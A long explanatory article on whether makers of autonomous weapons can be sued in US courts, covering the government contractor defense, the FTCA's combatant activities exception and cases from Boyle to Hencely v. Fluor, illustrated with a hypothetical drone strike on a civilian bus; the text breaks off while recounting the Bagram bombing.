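# The US government contractor defense and combatant activities exception for makers of autonomous weapons

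## Who can be sued when a US weapon causes harm

Arms makers have relied on two parts of US federal law when people hurt by military equipment sue them: the government contractor defense and the combatant activities exception. The Supreme Court created the government contractor defense in 1988. It bars some state-law claims over a product's design against a contractor that built what the government specified. The combatant activities exception is a clause in a 1946 statute that keeps the government immune from claims arising from wartime combat. Several federal appeals courts extended that clause to contractors. The Supreme Court rejected their approach in *Hencely v. Fluor* on April 22, 2026, so older statements that contractors have broad immunity for what happens in battle are out of date.

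The change matters to the makers of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Suppose US forces fighting abroad activate one, and it destroys a bus full of civilians because its software classified the bus as a troop carrier, though no commander intended this. The passengers' families sue the company that made the weapon in tort, which is a civil claim for damages over a wrongful injury, usually under state law.

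### Why the families would not sue the United States

Sovereign immunity bars suits against the United States unless the government has consented, even when its forces chose to use the weapon that caused the harm. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946 gives that consent for torts, on certain conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Are State Tort Claims Against Military Contractors Preempted?* (2025) summarizes them. The claim must be for money damages over injury, death or lost property. A federal employee must have caused the harm by negligent or wrongful conduct within the scope of the job, and a private person must be liable for the same conduct under the law of the place where it occurred.

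The Act limits the suits it allows through a list of exceptions at 28 U.S.C. § 2680. Three of them are relevant to the bus example, and any one would be enough to end a suit against the United States.

The discretionary function exception, § 2680(a), preserves the government's immunity from claims based on performing or failing to perform "a discretionary function or duty . . . whether or not the discretion involved be abused." It covers policy choices such as which weapon to buy and what error rate to tolerate, even when those choices are bad.

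The combatant activities exception, § 2680(j), covers claims "arising out of the combatant activities of the military or naval forces ..." An attack on a supposed enemy vehicle in a war zone is a clear example of such an activity.

The last is the foreign country exception, § 2680(k), which excludes "[a]ny claim arising in a foreign country." Lawyers used to argue that it did not apply when an injury abroad resulted from a careless decision made in the United States. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), holding that the exception applies to any injury suffered abroad, wherever the careless act took place. The families therefore cannot avoid the exception by showing that the mistake was made at the Pentagon.

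People harmed by a US weapon also cannot sue the operator or the commander, because the Westfall Act of 1988 protects federal employees from personal tort liability for what they do within the scope of their jobs. The military sometimes makes condolence payments to civilians it has harmed, but these are voluntary, and civilians cannot sue for them.

Injured soldiers face a further bar that is not in the text of the FTCA. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), which combined a claim over a soldier's death in a barracks fire with two claims that army surgeons had been negligent, the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable under the Act for injuries to service members that arise out of activity incident to their service. The rule matters most for injuries inside the United States. If an autonomous weapon shoots a soldier during an exercise in Nevada, the foreign country exception does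 not apply and the combatant activities exception probably does not either, but *Feres* still bars a suit against the government.

### Why the maker is in a different position

The exceptions in § 2680 do not protect the maker directly. They limit claims against the United States, and the Act's definition of a federal agency, in § 2671, excludes "any contractor with the United States." The Supreme Court applied that exclusion in *United States v. Orleans* (1976), after a car accident on an outing run by a local antipoverty agency that depended on federal money. The Court held that federal funding and federal rules did not make the agency part of the government. The test was whether the government supervised its day-to-day operations. *Orleans* was an attempt to make the United States pay for someone else's negligence, but the same test applies when a contractor seeks the government's protection.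 A weapons company that runs its own factories and employs its own engineers is not a federal agency, so it cannot claim the Act's exceptions.

Congress can protect contractors by statute. It did so for atomic weapons testing, an example the injured soldier in *Hencely* gave the Supreme Court, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has passed nothing comparable for weapons in general, so any protection for the maker of the weapon that hit the bus has to come from judges, through preemption. Preemption displaces state law that conflicts with federal law or, in rare areas, with a uniquely federal interest.

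That protection originates in *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The company had built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract to improve navigation, and landowners sued it for washing away about 95 acres of their land. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, holding that a contractor is not liable for merely carrying out what Congress has validly authorized. The protection does not apply if the contractor exceeds its authority or if the government had no power to confer it.

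*Yearsley* fits best when the government itself decided on the thing that caused the damage, as it did with the dikes, so it fits the bus attack less well. The maker would argue that it delivered the weapon the contract called for. The families would answer that nobody authorized a weapon that attacks buses, and that the government did not order careless engineering. The precedent is also arguably weaker for arms makers because the landowners could still seek compensation from the government for the taking of their property, whereas the families have no claim against the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court later set a more specific rule for defective equipment, a three-part test centered on the government's approval of the design.

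Contractors have also raised other defenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* (2014) describes the political question doctrine, under which courts decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. Contractors had had mixed results with it by then. Some courts had also given contractors a version of federal employees' personal immunity, but only for work that involved discretion. A contract may also require the government to indemnify the maker, in which case the suit can still proceed but the government ultimately pays. Without such a promise, the maker may have to pay by itself. In *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court refused to let a manufacturer recover from the government what it might owe to an injured military pilot.

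### When a maker can appeal

A contractor refused *Yearsley* protection at the start of a case must now usually wait until the case ends to appeal. The Supreme Court settled this on February 25, 2026, in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026). GEO runs private detention facilities for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and former detainees had brought a proposed class action claiming that its work policies were unlawful (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026, *Feb 25 Supreme Court Update*). The trial court refused to apply *Yearsley*, and GEO sought an immediate appeal.

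Federal appeals courts normally hear only final decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* sets out a narrow exception for an order that conclusively settles a disputed question, concerns an important issue separate from the merits, and would be effectively unreviewable after judgment. An order denying immunity from suit can qualify because immunity includes a right not to stand trial, which an appeal after the trial cannot restore. But *Yearsley* "provides a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit," Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the opinion, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). True immunities protect people even when they have broken the law, while *Yearsley* helps only a contractor whose conduct was lawful because the government validly authorized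 it. An appeals court can correct a mistake about that after final judgment.

All nine justices agreed on the result, and seven joined Kagan's reasoning in full, according to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately, uneasy about letting a judge-made doctrine define rights of appeal.

The ruling mainly raises a weapons maker's litigation costs and weakens its bargaining position. A maker that loses an early motion must now hand over documents, have its engineers testify under oath and perhaps face a jury before an appeals court considers the defense, which gives it a strong reason to settle. The Court ruled only on *Yearsley*, but *Boyle* also supplies a defense to liability, so a maker relying on it probably shouldn't get an earlier appeal either. A trial judge may still certify a disputed legal question for immediate review under 28 U.S.C. §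 1292(b), though the appeals court can decline to take it.

### The claims and the people who bring them

How far a defense reaches depends on what the plaintiff says went wrong. Four kinds of claim are likely against the maker of an autonomous weapon:

- A design defect is a danger in the product as planned. The families might allege that the targeting software worked exactly as its engineers intended and still could not reliably tell a bus from a troop carrier, so that every copy had the same flaw.
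- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the plan, such as a misaligned sensor on one unit or a corrupted copy of the software.
- In a failure-to-warn claim, the maker knew of a danger (a higher error rate in dust, say) and did not tell the people who needed to know.
- Negligent service concerns work rather than a product. Contractor staff might maintain the weapon badly, or retrain its software on poor data between missions.

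Negligence has the same basic elements in each setting. The plaintiff must show a legal duty, a failure to take the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken, a causal link to the injury, and actual harm.

Whether a flaw counts as a design defect or a manufacturing defect can decide the case. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993), the families of six Marines sued a missile maker after a missile fired from a US aircraft struck the Marines' vehicle in Kuwait. They blamed a manufacturing defect, but a federal court in California held the maker immune because the government was so deeply involved in producing the missile. Twenty years later, in *McMahon v. General Dynamics*, a federal court in New Jersey refused to extend the *Boyle* defense to a manufacturing defect in a machine gun, reasoning that a production error is not a policy choice. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service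 described whether the defense covers manufacturing defects as unsettled.

Failure to warn may be the weakest claim against a maker that told its customer about the product's risks. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. If the military had then built such a model into a weapon, it would have had difficulty claiming that it had not been warned. Such a weapon may also have several makers, since one company can build the airframe and another the software that picks the target.

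US soldiers and their families have brought many of the leading cases, including *Boyle* and *Hencely*. *Feres* leaves them without a claim against the government, and courts have generally refused to extend the *Feres* rule to contractors, so the maker is often the only defendant left. Friendly fire is a current concern with autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would protect US service members from such incidents and set a deadline of June 26 for the answer (Gallego, 2026).

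US civilians are sometimes better placed to sue. Someone injured by a stray weapon near a domestic test range can sue the maker, and can also sue the United States unless the discretionary function exception applies. But the foreign country exception applies to an American journalist injured abroad as it does to anyone else.

Foreign civilians, such as the families of the bus passengers, can sue only the maker. They would ordinarily have to sue where the company is incorporated or has its headquarters, and the court would first have to decide whether to apply that state's tort law or the law of the country where the attack happened. Much of the evidence would be classified.

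### What the Pentagon requires of an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The definition includes weapons whose operators can step in and stop an attack, as long as the weapon can choose targets without them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model, so a missile sent to find and destroy any tank of that model is autonomous.

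Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but a person doesn't have to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service explains that a human has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

The directive requires realistic testing of hardware and software, including against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. Changes made after initial operational testing need their own tests to check that they have not degraded critical safety features. The directive still allows some risk of failure. Minimizing failures means reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," which leaves the department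 to decide what is acceptable.

Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of senior approval. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. An approved weapon may have to repeat both rounds if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised weapons that protect bases from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but a law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires notice to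 Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

These duties fall on the department, not its suppliers, and an internal policy like this does not ordinarily give injured people a right to sue. But under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), officials have no protected discretion where a federal policy prescribes a specific course of action, so an official who skipped a mandatory review would have trouble invoking the discretionary function exception. The other two exceptions would still defeat the families' claim against the government. In a suit against the maker, the review files would probably be the best evidence of what the government knew about the weapon and what it approved.

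The 2023 text may no longer be in force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, issued on June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was about September 3. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged tighter definitions. At that time, both houses of Congress also had draft provisions on the subject, but their passage was uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 version is the latest that can be confirmed, so anyone preparing a suit would need to check for a newer one.

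The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The directive is now due for review every year, so two weapons used in the same war could have been approved under different versions. A court would need to know which version applied when officials approved the weapon that caused the harm.

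## Whether the government chose the design

A weapons maker's main answer to a design claim is the government contractor defense, which *Hencely* did not overturn. The maker must show that the government made the design choice the plaintiffs are challenging. If the families of the bus passengers blame the targeting software, the defense will depend largely on how closely officials examined that software before they bought it.

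### The helicopter hatch

On April 27, 1983, a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the builder, the Sikorsky division of United Technologies, under Virginia law. According to Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the father alleged that Sikorsky had botched a repair to the automatic flight controls, which caused the crash. He also alleged that Sikorsky had designed an escape hatch that opened outward, so water pressure held it shut in a submerged helicopter, and that other equipment obstructed the handle.

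The jury awarded $725,000 without specifying which complaint it accepted. An appeals court overturned the award. It found no proof that Sikorsky, rather than the Navy, had done the faulty repair work, and it held that a "military contractor defense" covered the hatch. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four that such a defense exists, but sent the case back. The justices could not tell whether the appeals judges had found the evidence too weak for any reasonable jury to rule against Sikorsky or had weighed it themselves, which is the jury's job. A maker with a good defense may therefore still face a trial if the facts about government approval are in dispute.

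With no statute to rely on, Scalia had to explain why federal law displaced Virginia law. He began with the few "uniquely federal interests" that courts had already recognized, which included the government's rights under its own contracts and the personal liability of federal officials. He reasoned that suits over military equipment come close to both, and that *Yearsley* had already protected a contractor for doing the government's work. He also argued that a contractor facing liability will either refuse to build what the government wants or charge more for it.

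A federal interest displaces state law only where the two significantly conflict, and Scalia gave two examples where they do not. In the first, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not its construction, while state law requires a certain safety feature. The manufacturer can satisfy both, so state law applies. In the second, a procurement officer orders stock helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outward. The government has no significant interest in that feature, so a suit over it can go ahead. Boyle's case was different because the contract specifications showed the kind of hatch that his father argued Virginia law forbade.

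Scalia still needed a rule for telling the cases apart. The appeals court had relied on *Feres*, the bar on service members' suits against the government. He thought this was too broad, since even the seller of a stock helicopter would escape liability whenever the victim was a soldier. *Feres* also does not cover civilians, and he did not think a civilian should be able to use state tort law to regulate the noise of a fighter's engines. He relied instead on the discretionary function exception. Choosing a design for military equipment involves trading safety against combat effectiveness. A jury that holds the contractor liable for the design is second-guessing that choice, and the government will eventually bear the cost through higher prices. Because the defense rests on that exception and not on *Feres*, it applies to suits by the bus passengers' families as well as by soldiers.

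Industry still makes the price argument, for example in the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *Covering the Contractors* (2017). Justice William Brennan doubted it in a dissent joined by two colleagues. Tort law aims to make designers prevent injuries when prevention costs less than the injuries would. The government already bears much of the cost when a service member dies, so liability might save it money.

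Brennan's main objection was that the decision belonged to Congress. Contractors had campaigned for protection for years, and Congress had passed none of the bills he listed, which went back to 1979 and included House and Senate bills of 1986 that would have limited contractors' liability. He also noted that if the helicopter had crashed three miles farther out, a federal statute on deaths at sea would have let the family sue. Scalia replied that the outcome under that statute would not necessarily have been different. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote separately that Congress was better placed to balance an efficient military against individual rights. The majority rejected these arguments, but lower courts took up one of Brennan's narrower concerns, that a company could gain protection with "a rubber stamp" from an officer who never noticed the defect.

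### What the maker has to prove

The defense bars a state-law design claim if the United States approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the United States of any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not. A supplier that does not meet all three conditions loses the defense, but the plaintiffs must still prove their case.

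A government signature on a contractor's drawings does not by itself prove approval. In January 1982 five Navy divers died in a flooded chamber on the submarine *Grayback*, because a ventilation valve was not fully open and a vacuum formed as they drained the water. The Navy had set out its basic concept in a 339-page document, with two pages and a diagram on the diving system. General Dynamics then produced 71 pages of working drawings, and a government employee signed each drawing in a box marked "approved." Reavley (1989), in *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp*, noted that the Navy never formally reviewed the safety of the system before the accident. The trial judge put 80% of the fault on the company, and the appeals court upheld the judgment for the families.

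The outcome in *Trevino* depended on who had exercised discretion over the defective feature. If the contractor made the real decision, the government does not make it its own by stamping the drawings. Smith (2010), in *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation*, applied the same idea to a company that had dug out old structures near New Orleans levees and refilled the holes. The plaintiffs blamed the refilling for floods during Hurricane Katrina. The Army Corps of Engineers had reviewed many of the company's plans, but it required only that the fill be clean, uncontaminated and not full of debris. The defense failed because these requirements left the choice of material to the company, and precise specifications for one part of a project do not protect a contractor on the other parts.

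According to Smith, the specifications must cover the feature that the plaintiffs blame but need not mention the specific danger, which helps contractors. The Corps would have had to specify the fill and how the company compacted it, but would not have had to consider water seeping under the levees.

The government can approve a design that the contractor wrote, and even one that began as a list of performance goals, if officials then review the design itself. The F-16 fighter is the model for such review. Captain Theodore Harduvel died when his F-16 hit a mountain in South Korea in 1982. His widow argued that wires had rubbed together until they shorted, cutting power to his instruments, and a jury awarded her $3.1 million. Lewis Powell, a retired Supreme Court justice sitting with the appeals court, reversed the award in *Harduvel v. General Dynamics Corp* (1989). General Dynamics had drafted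 the specifications, but Air Force engineers examined the drawings, ran their own analysis and held several formal design reviews. One group worked only on the electrical system.

*Harduvel* is also the main authority on conformity, which Powell equated with whether a product has a manufacturing defect. He described a design defect as an intended configuration that produces unwanted results. The F-16 had more than eleven miles of tightly packed wire, and rubbing was a risk in every aircraft, so the flaw was in the design. The widow pointed to a military specification that prohibited wires from rubbing. Powell answered that a general prohibition for all military aircraft could not make every instance of rubbing a manufacturing defect.

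Plaintiffs cannot avoid the defense just by calling a design defect a manufacturing defect, because federal law decides which it is. Florida law presumed a manufacturing defect when an accident had destroyed the product and the plaintiff had ruled out other causes. Powell refused to apply that presumption because crashes often destroy military equipment. The same reasoning would hurt plaintiffs suing over an attack drone that blows itself up on its target. They would need other evidence, such as the software image loaded on that drone, to prove that the drone differed from the approved version. But a manufacturing claim backed by real evidence can survive. In *Bailey v. McDonnell Douglas* (1993), Judge Barksdale revived one that a trial court had dismissed together with a design claim.

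The warning requirement depends on what the maker actually knew. Scalia added it because a supplier that might lose the contract by disclosing risks, and would face no penalty for staying quiet, would otherwise have a reason to withhold them. General Dynamics easily met this requirement. The Air Force had known about the rubbing wires since 1979 or 1980, and much of the company's knowledge came from Air Force field reports. The widow argued that the company had still failed to convey how serious the problem was, but she had no evidence that it knew of a graver danger than the Air Force did.

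### Precise specifications for software that learns

The defense can cover equipment that depends on software. In February 2007 an Army Chinook helicopter crashed in Afghanistan after one of its engines suddenly shut down, killing eight servicemen and severely injuring fourteen. An initial Army investigation suggested that the engine's control computer was responsible. In *Getz v. Boeing Co*, Wilken (2010) applied the government contractor defense and ruled without a trial for Boeing, Honeywell and the maker of the engine control. Wallace (2011), writing for the appeals court in *Getz v. The Boeing Co*, affirmed the ruling.

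Engine control software of that kind follows rules that engineers write, and a reviewer can compare each rule with a requirement. The software that recognizes targets in an autonomous weapon usually learns from examples. Engineers choose the training images, the structure of the model and the level of confidence it must reach before the weapon attacks, but training produces millions of numerical settings that nobody chose individually. The software can therefore treat some buses as troop carriers even though no engineer wrote, and no official approved, an instruction to do so.

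Under the *Katrina* ruling, officials must have considered the design feature but need not have considered the particular failure. If they reviewed the training images, debated the confidence level and approved both, the maker could argue that the government chose the design even though nobody foresaw the failure involving the bus.

The harder problem is that the contract may contain only performance specifications. Such a specification states what the government wants and not how to make it, according to a description the Federal Circuit (1988) quoted in a dispute over light fixtures. LexBlog's *Differentiating Between Design and Performance Specifications* (2025) describes the opposite type, which sets measurements, tolerances and materials and allows no deviation. Both sources deal with disputes between contractors and the government, where who pays for a bad specification depends partly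 on its type. The distinction also fits *Boyle*, since "recognize military vehicles with at most 1% errors" looks very much like that opinion's example of an order for an air conditioner with a stated cooling capacity.

The maker's best reply is that the government did far more than state a number. The tests and reviews under Directive 3000.09 should have produced extensive records showing that officials watched the weapon work, read the results and accepted it. Those records would show more government involvement than the signatures in *Trevino* did. But test results mostly show how often a weapon fails, while the F-16 reviewers had studied the wiring itself. A court would have to decide whether accepting a product's behavior amounts to approving its design.

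Whether the government chose the design probably depends on what the plaintiffs say the maker should have done. If they argue that nobody should field a weapon with a 1% error rate, they are attacking a trade-off that the government made, and the defense should bar the claim. If they argue that the maker could have met the 1% limit and also trained the software on more pictures of buses, the maker could have obeyed both the contract and state law. *Boyle* then gives the maker little protection unless officials had decided on the training data, so a well-advised plaintiff would plead this narrower claim.

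A model retrained on new data may respond differently to the same image, and records about the old version do not show that officials approved the new one.

### A hypothetical error rate

Suppose a contract requires a target recognizer to misclassify the vehicle it is shown in at most 1% of trials. In 10,000 acceptance trials it makes 60 errors, a rate of 0.6%. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 0.8%, so the recognizer passes comfortably and the government accepts it. In the field, the weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills the passengers.

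The maker would satisfy the conformity element despite that death, because the contract allowed some errors, including this one. Every copy of the software would have made the same mistake with the same image, which in *Harduvel*'s terms is an intended configuration with an unwanted result. The families would have to contest whether the government had really approved the feature they blame.

If the field error rate is 4%, how much this proves depends on the number of attacks. A recognizer with a true error rate of 1%, the limit, would still make at least one error in 25 attacks about 22% of the time. In 1,000 attacks it would make about ten errors, so chance does not plausibly explain the forty that a 4% rate represents.

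Even 40 errors in 1,000 would not prove that the weapon failed to conform to its specification. If the contract set a 1% error limit only for the conditions of the acceptance tests, such as open desert by day, and the military used the weapon in a city at dusk, the software may have met its specification, which did not cover those conditions. If the limit also covered cities at dusk, the weapon did not conform and the maker loses the defense. The maker could cite *Harduvel* and call the limit a mere performance goal, but that ruling dealt with a general instruction for all military aircraft. A numerical limit negotiated for one product is much more like a real specification.

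A low average error rate can also conceal a dangerously high error rate on one kind of object. Suppose only 300 of the 10,000 test images showed buses, and all 60 errors were on those images. The recognizer would still pass at 0.6%, but it would misclassify one bus in five. The maker would have conformed to the contract, so its defense would depend on whether it knew about the problem with buses and, if so, whether it told the government.

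### What the maker knew and whom it warned

The maker of learned software will often know its weaknesses better than the customer does, because the maker holds the training data, the records of discarded versions and the results of internal tests. The F-16's builder, by contrast, learned much of what it knew from the Air Force. If the company in the hypothetical had sorted the software's errors by vehicle type, seen the figure for buses and reported only the overall 0.6%, it would lose the defense unless the government already knew. Handing over the raw results might preserve the defense, but a jury could doubt that officials would find the pattern on their own.

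A company that never sorted the errors would have nothing specific to disclose, so the rule gives makers some reason to test less, or at least not to look closely at results that have already passed. Scalia considered a stricter alternative for contractors that had a real part in the design. It would have protected them only if they warned the government of the risks and told it of the safer designs they reasonably knew of, and the government then clearly authorized the dangerous design. He rejected this alternative because it would discourage contractors from helping with design and leave them at risk of liability unless they found every defect.

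Several things limit a maker's incentive to avoid looking for dangers. A maker that tests little may fail the government's acceptance trials, and it will have less evidence that officials reviewed the design. Plaintiffs could argue that a company knew of a danger if it knew it had never tested its recognizer on buses, though a court might call that only a failure to investigate. The government can remove most of the incentive through its contracts, for example by requiring test results for each type of civilian vehicle. Where it does not, the worry that the defense discourages testing seems justified.

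Even when the defense covers the design and the maker has told the government about a danger, a plaintiff can bring a separate claim over missing instructions for operators. In *Butler v. Ingalls Shipbuilding* (1996), a federal appeals court let such a claim proceed because the shipbuilder had not shown that its contract with the Navy conflicted with a state-law duty to warn. The claim in *Getz* failed because the Army controlled the content of the helicopter's operator manual. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the contractors had to show only that the Army's approval or disapproval of particular warnings conflicted with the state-law duty, not that the Army had forbidden further warnings or dictated their wording. The maker of an autonomous weapon would therefore want records showing that officials reviewed each warning in the manual. If the military left the manual to the company,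 *Butler* is the closer precedent.

### Weapons sold as finished products

Some companies develop a weapon with their own money and then offer it to the military as a finished product. If officials order it by model number, the maker, like the seller of the stock helicopter, has no defense to a design claim. A company that keeps its training data and model secret from the government, perhaps to protect its lead over competitors, would also struggle to prove that officials approved them.

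The maker of a commercial product may be able to use the defense when the military asks for modifications. If officials review a commercial drone's recognizer and require a higher confidence level before it attacks, the maker can defend that setting as the government's choice. That review does not protect a battery or navigation system that officials never examined. *Harduvel* rejected the comparison with stock equipment because the Air Force and the company had developed the F-16 together, so the history of each feature matters more than whether the product is also sold as stock equipment.

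The government can approve a defective design by reordering the product after it learns of the defect. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), a contractor sold the government replacement parts with a design defect. Officials had not known about the defect when they approved the original specifications, but they knew about it when they reordered the part. The court held that the defense applied because reordering with that knowledge was itself a government choice. By the same reasoning, the maker of an autonomous weapon might have no defense for a bus destroyed in the first month of use, but gain one for later attacks if it reported the problem in full and the military then ordered more of the same version.

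## Whether the harm was the military's own act in combat

A maker that cannot show that the government chose the design may still invoke the combatant activities exception, arguing that the injury came from combat, where state tort law does not apply. Until 2026 this was the broader of the two defenses, because a maker did not have to prove what officials had examined or approved. *Hencely* narrowed it to something much closer to the defense in *Boyle*.

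### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

The leading weapons case involved much the same mistake as the attack on the bus. In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the US Navy began protecting Kuwaiti oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and was soon fighting Iranian vessels. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had just fired on Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a joint civilian and military airport. The ship carried Aegis, a computerized air defense system. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

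Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the ship negligently. They also sued companies that had helped build Aegis, blaming design defects for the misidentification. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

Congress had not declared war, so the claim against the government depended on whether the attack had still happened in a "time of war." Judge Stephen Reinhardt pointed out that US forces had also fought in Korea, Vietnam, Panama, Grenada and Kuwait without a declaration. He read the phrase to mean a period when the executive branch has deliberately committed US forces to an organized series of hostile encounters, on a significant scale, with another nation's military. That definition covers many modern conflicts, but it fits less well with a single drone strike or a campaign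 against a non-state militia.

Reinhardt then gave three reasons why Congress would keep tort law out of combat. Fear of lawsuits might make troops cautious when they need to be bold. It would make little sense to compensate the few people troops injure through carelessness when each side is injuring so many others on purpose. And few Americans would want to punish troops for mistakes made while defending their own lives. The government was therefore immune whether or not the crew had been careful, and whether its missiles turned out to be "smart" or dumb.

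Because the companies had no sovereign immunity, Reinhardt relied on *Boyle* for the idea that the FTCA's exceptions can displace suits against contractors. He reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force. Aegis was meant to protect American sailors, not the people they fired at. If the Navy owed the passengers no duty, a suit against the manufacturers would create a duty that Congress had meant to rule out. He also stressed that the airliner had left a partly military airport, was flying near a combat zone and had not identified itself to the ship as civilian.

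This reasoning is hard on civilians. The passengers' claim failed because they were targets, even though they became targets only because of the error they were suing over.

### A missile that hit US troops

*Koohi* did not decide what a weapons maker owes to soldiers on its own side. On January 29, 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Air Force A-10 fired a Maverick missile that struck a Marine armored vehicle near the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Seven people died according to a US Marine Corps history, or six according to the court that heard the families' suit. The families blamed a manufacturing defect. They argued that *Koohi* covered only enemies, and that a missile maker owes reasonable care to the troops who depend on its product.

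Judge J. Spencer Letts of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California disagreed in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993). He wrote that soldiers necessarily accept the risk of death, and he saw no reason to compensate some families and not others according to how a soldier died. He also thought that wartime suppliers should worry more about speed than perfect workmanship, and that the government could discipline bad suppliers itself by ending their contracts or prosecuting them. Weapons with no civilian counterpart needed protection for a further reason, he reasoned, because even a suit over a manufacturing defect would expose their design.

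The facts of the case gave the point about speed little support, as Letts conceded in a footnote that, as far as anyone knew, manufacturers had made all the military hardware in that war during peacetime. Prosecutors did charge one supplier. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Lucas Aul, which made electronic parts for the missile's launcher, had admitted in a plea bargain to falsifying test results. The firm was cleared of causing the Marines' deaths, but the widow for whom the case is named still suspected that its parts or the missile were at fault.

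### Abu Ghraib and battlefield preemption

The broadest version of the defense came from a case about services. In 2003 the US military held detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where the company CACI supplied interrogators and Titan supplied interpreters. Seventeen named plaintiffs, former detainees or detainees' widows, alleged that the companies' employees had taken part in beatings, electric shocks and attacks with dogs, and that some victims had died.

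The trial judge protected a contractor only if its staff were under the military's direct command and exclusive operational control. Titan met this test, but CACI did not, partly because it had told its interrogators to report abuse to the company as well as to the military. On appeal, in the D.C. Circuit's *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), Judge Laurence Silberman objected that the test would deter contractors from reporting abuse to the military. He replaced it with a looser one, and both companies won. Under the new test, if a contractor was integrated into wartime combatant activities over which the military kept command authority, federal law barred any tort claim arising from that work.

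Silberman called this "battle-field preemption." In *Boyle*, state law and the contract had called for different hatches. Silberman thought preemption did not require such a specific clash, because applying tort law to a battlefield at all conflicted with federal policy. Soldiers would have to give depositions in these lawsuits, and contractors would defend themselves by blaming the military. Fifty states and the District of Columbia might each apply different rules to the same war.

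Judge Merrick Garland dissented. Nobody claimed that the military had ordered or authorized the abuse, which violated federal law and policy. The contracts had simply called for interrogators and interpreters, so they resembled the air conditioner contract in *Boyle*, not the helicopter contract. The FTCA expressly excludes contractors. If courts extended one of its exceptions to them anyway, Garland saw no reason not to extend the foreign country exception too, which would bar every suit against them over an injury abroad. He also noted that Silberman's rule protected contractors more than soldiers, who escape personal liability only if the attorney general certifies that they acted within the scope of their jobs. He distinguished *Koohi* because in that case "sailors fired the weapon."

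The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, the Carolinas and neighboring states, adopted Silberman's test in 2014. The New York-based Second Circuit rejected it in *Badilla v. Midwest Air Traffic Control Service, Inc* (2021). A civilian plane had crashed into a mountain near Kabul, and the estates of its crew blamed a military contractor's air traffic controller. The court required the contractor to show that the military had "specifically authorized or directed" the action behind the claim, in the words of Jenner & Block's *SCOTUS Denies Cert in Case about Preemption When Military Contractors Perform Combat-Related Functions*. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, which left appeals courts in conflict until *Hencely*.

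### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day in 2016, Army Specialist Winston Hencely, then 20, saw a man walking toward a holiday race at Bagram Airfield, the largest US base in Afghanistan. When Hencely tried to question him, the man set off a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, and Hencely suffered a fractured skull and permanent brain injuries. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a far worse attack.

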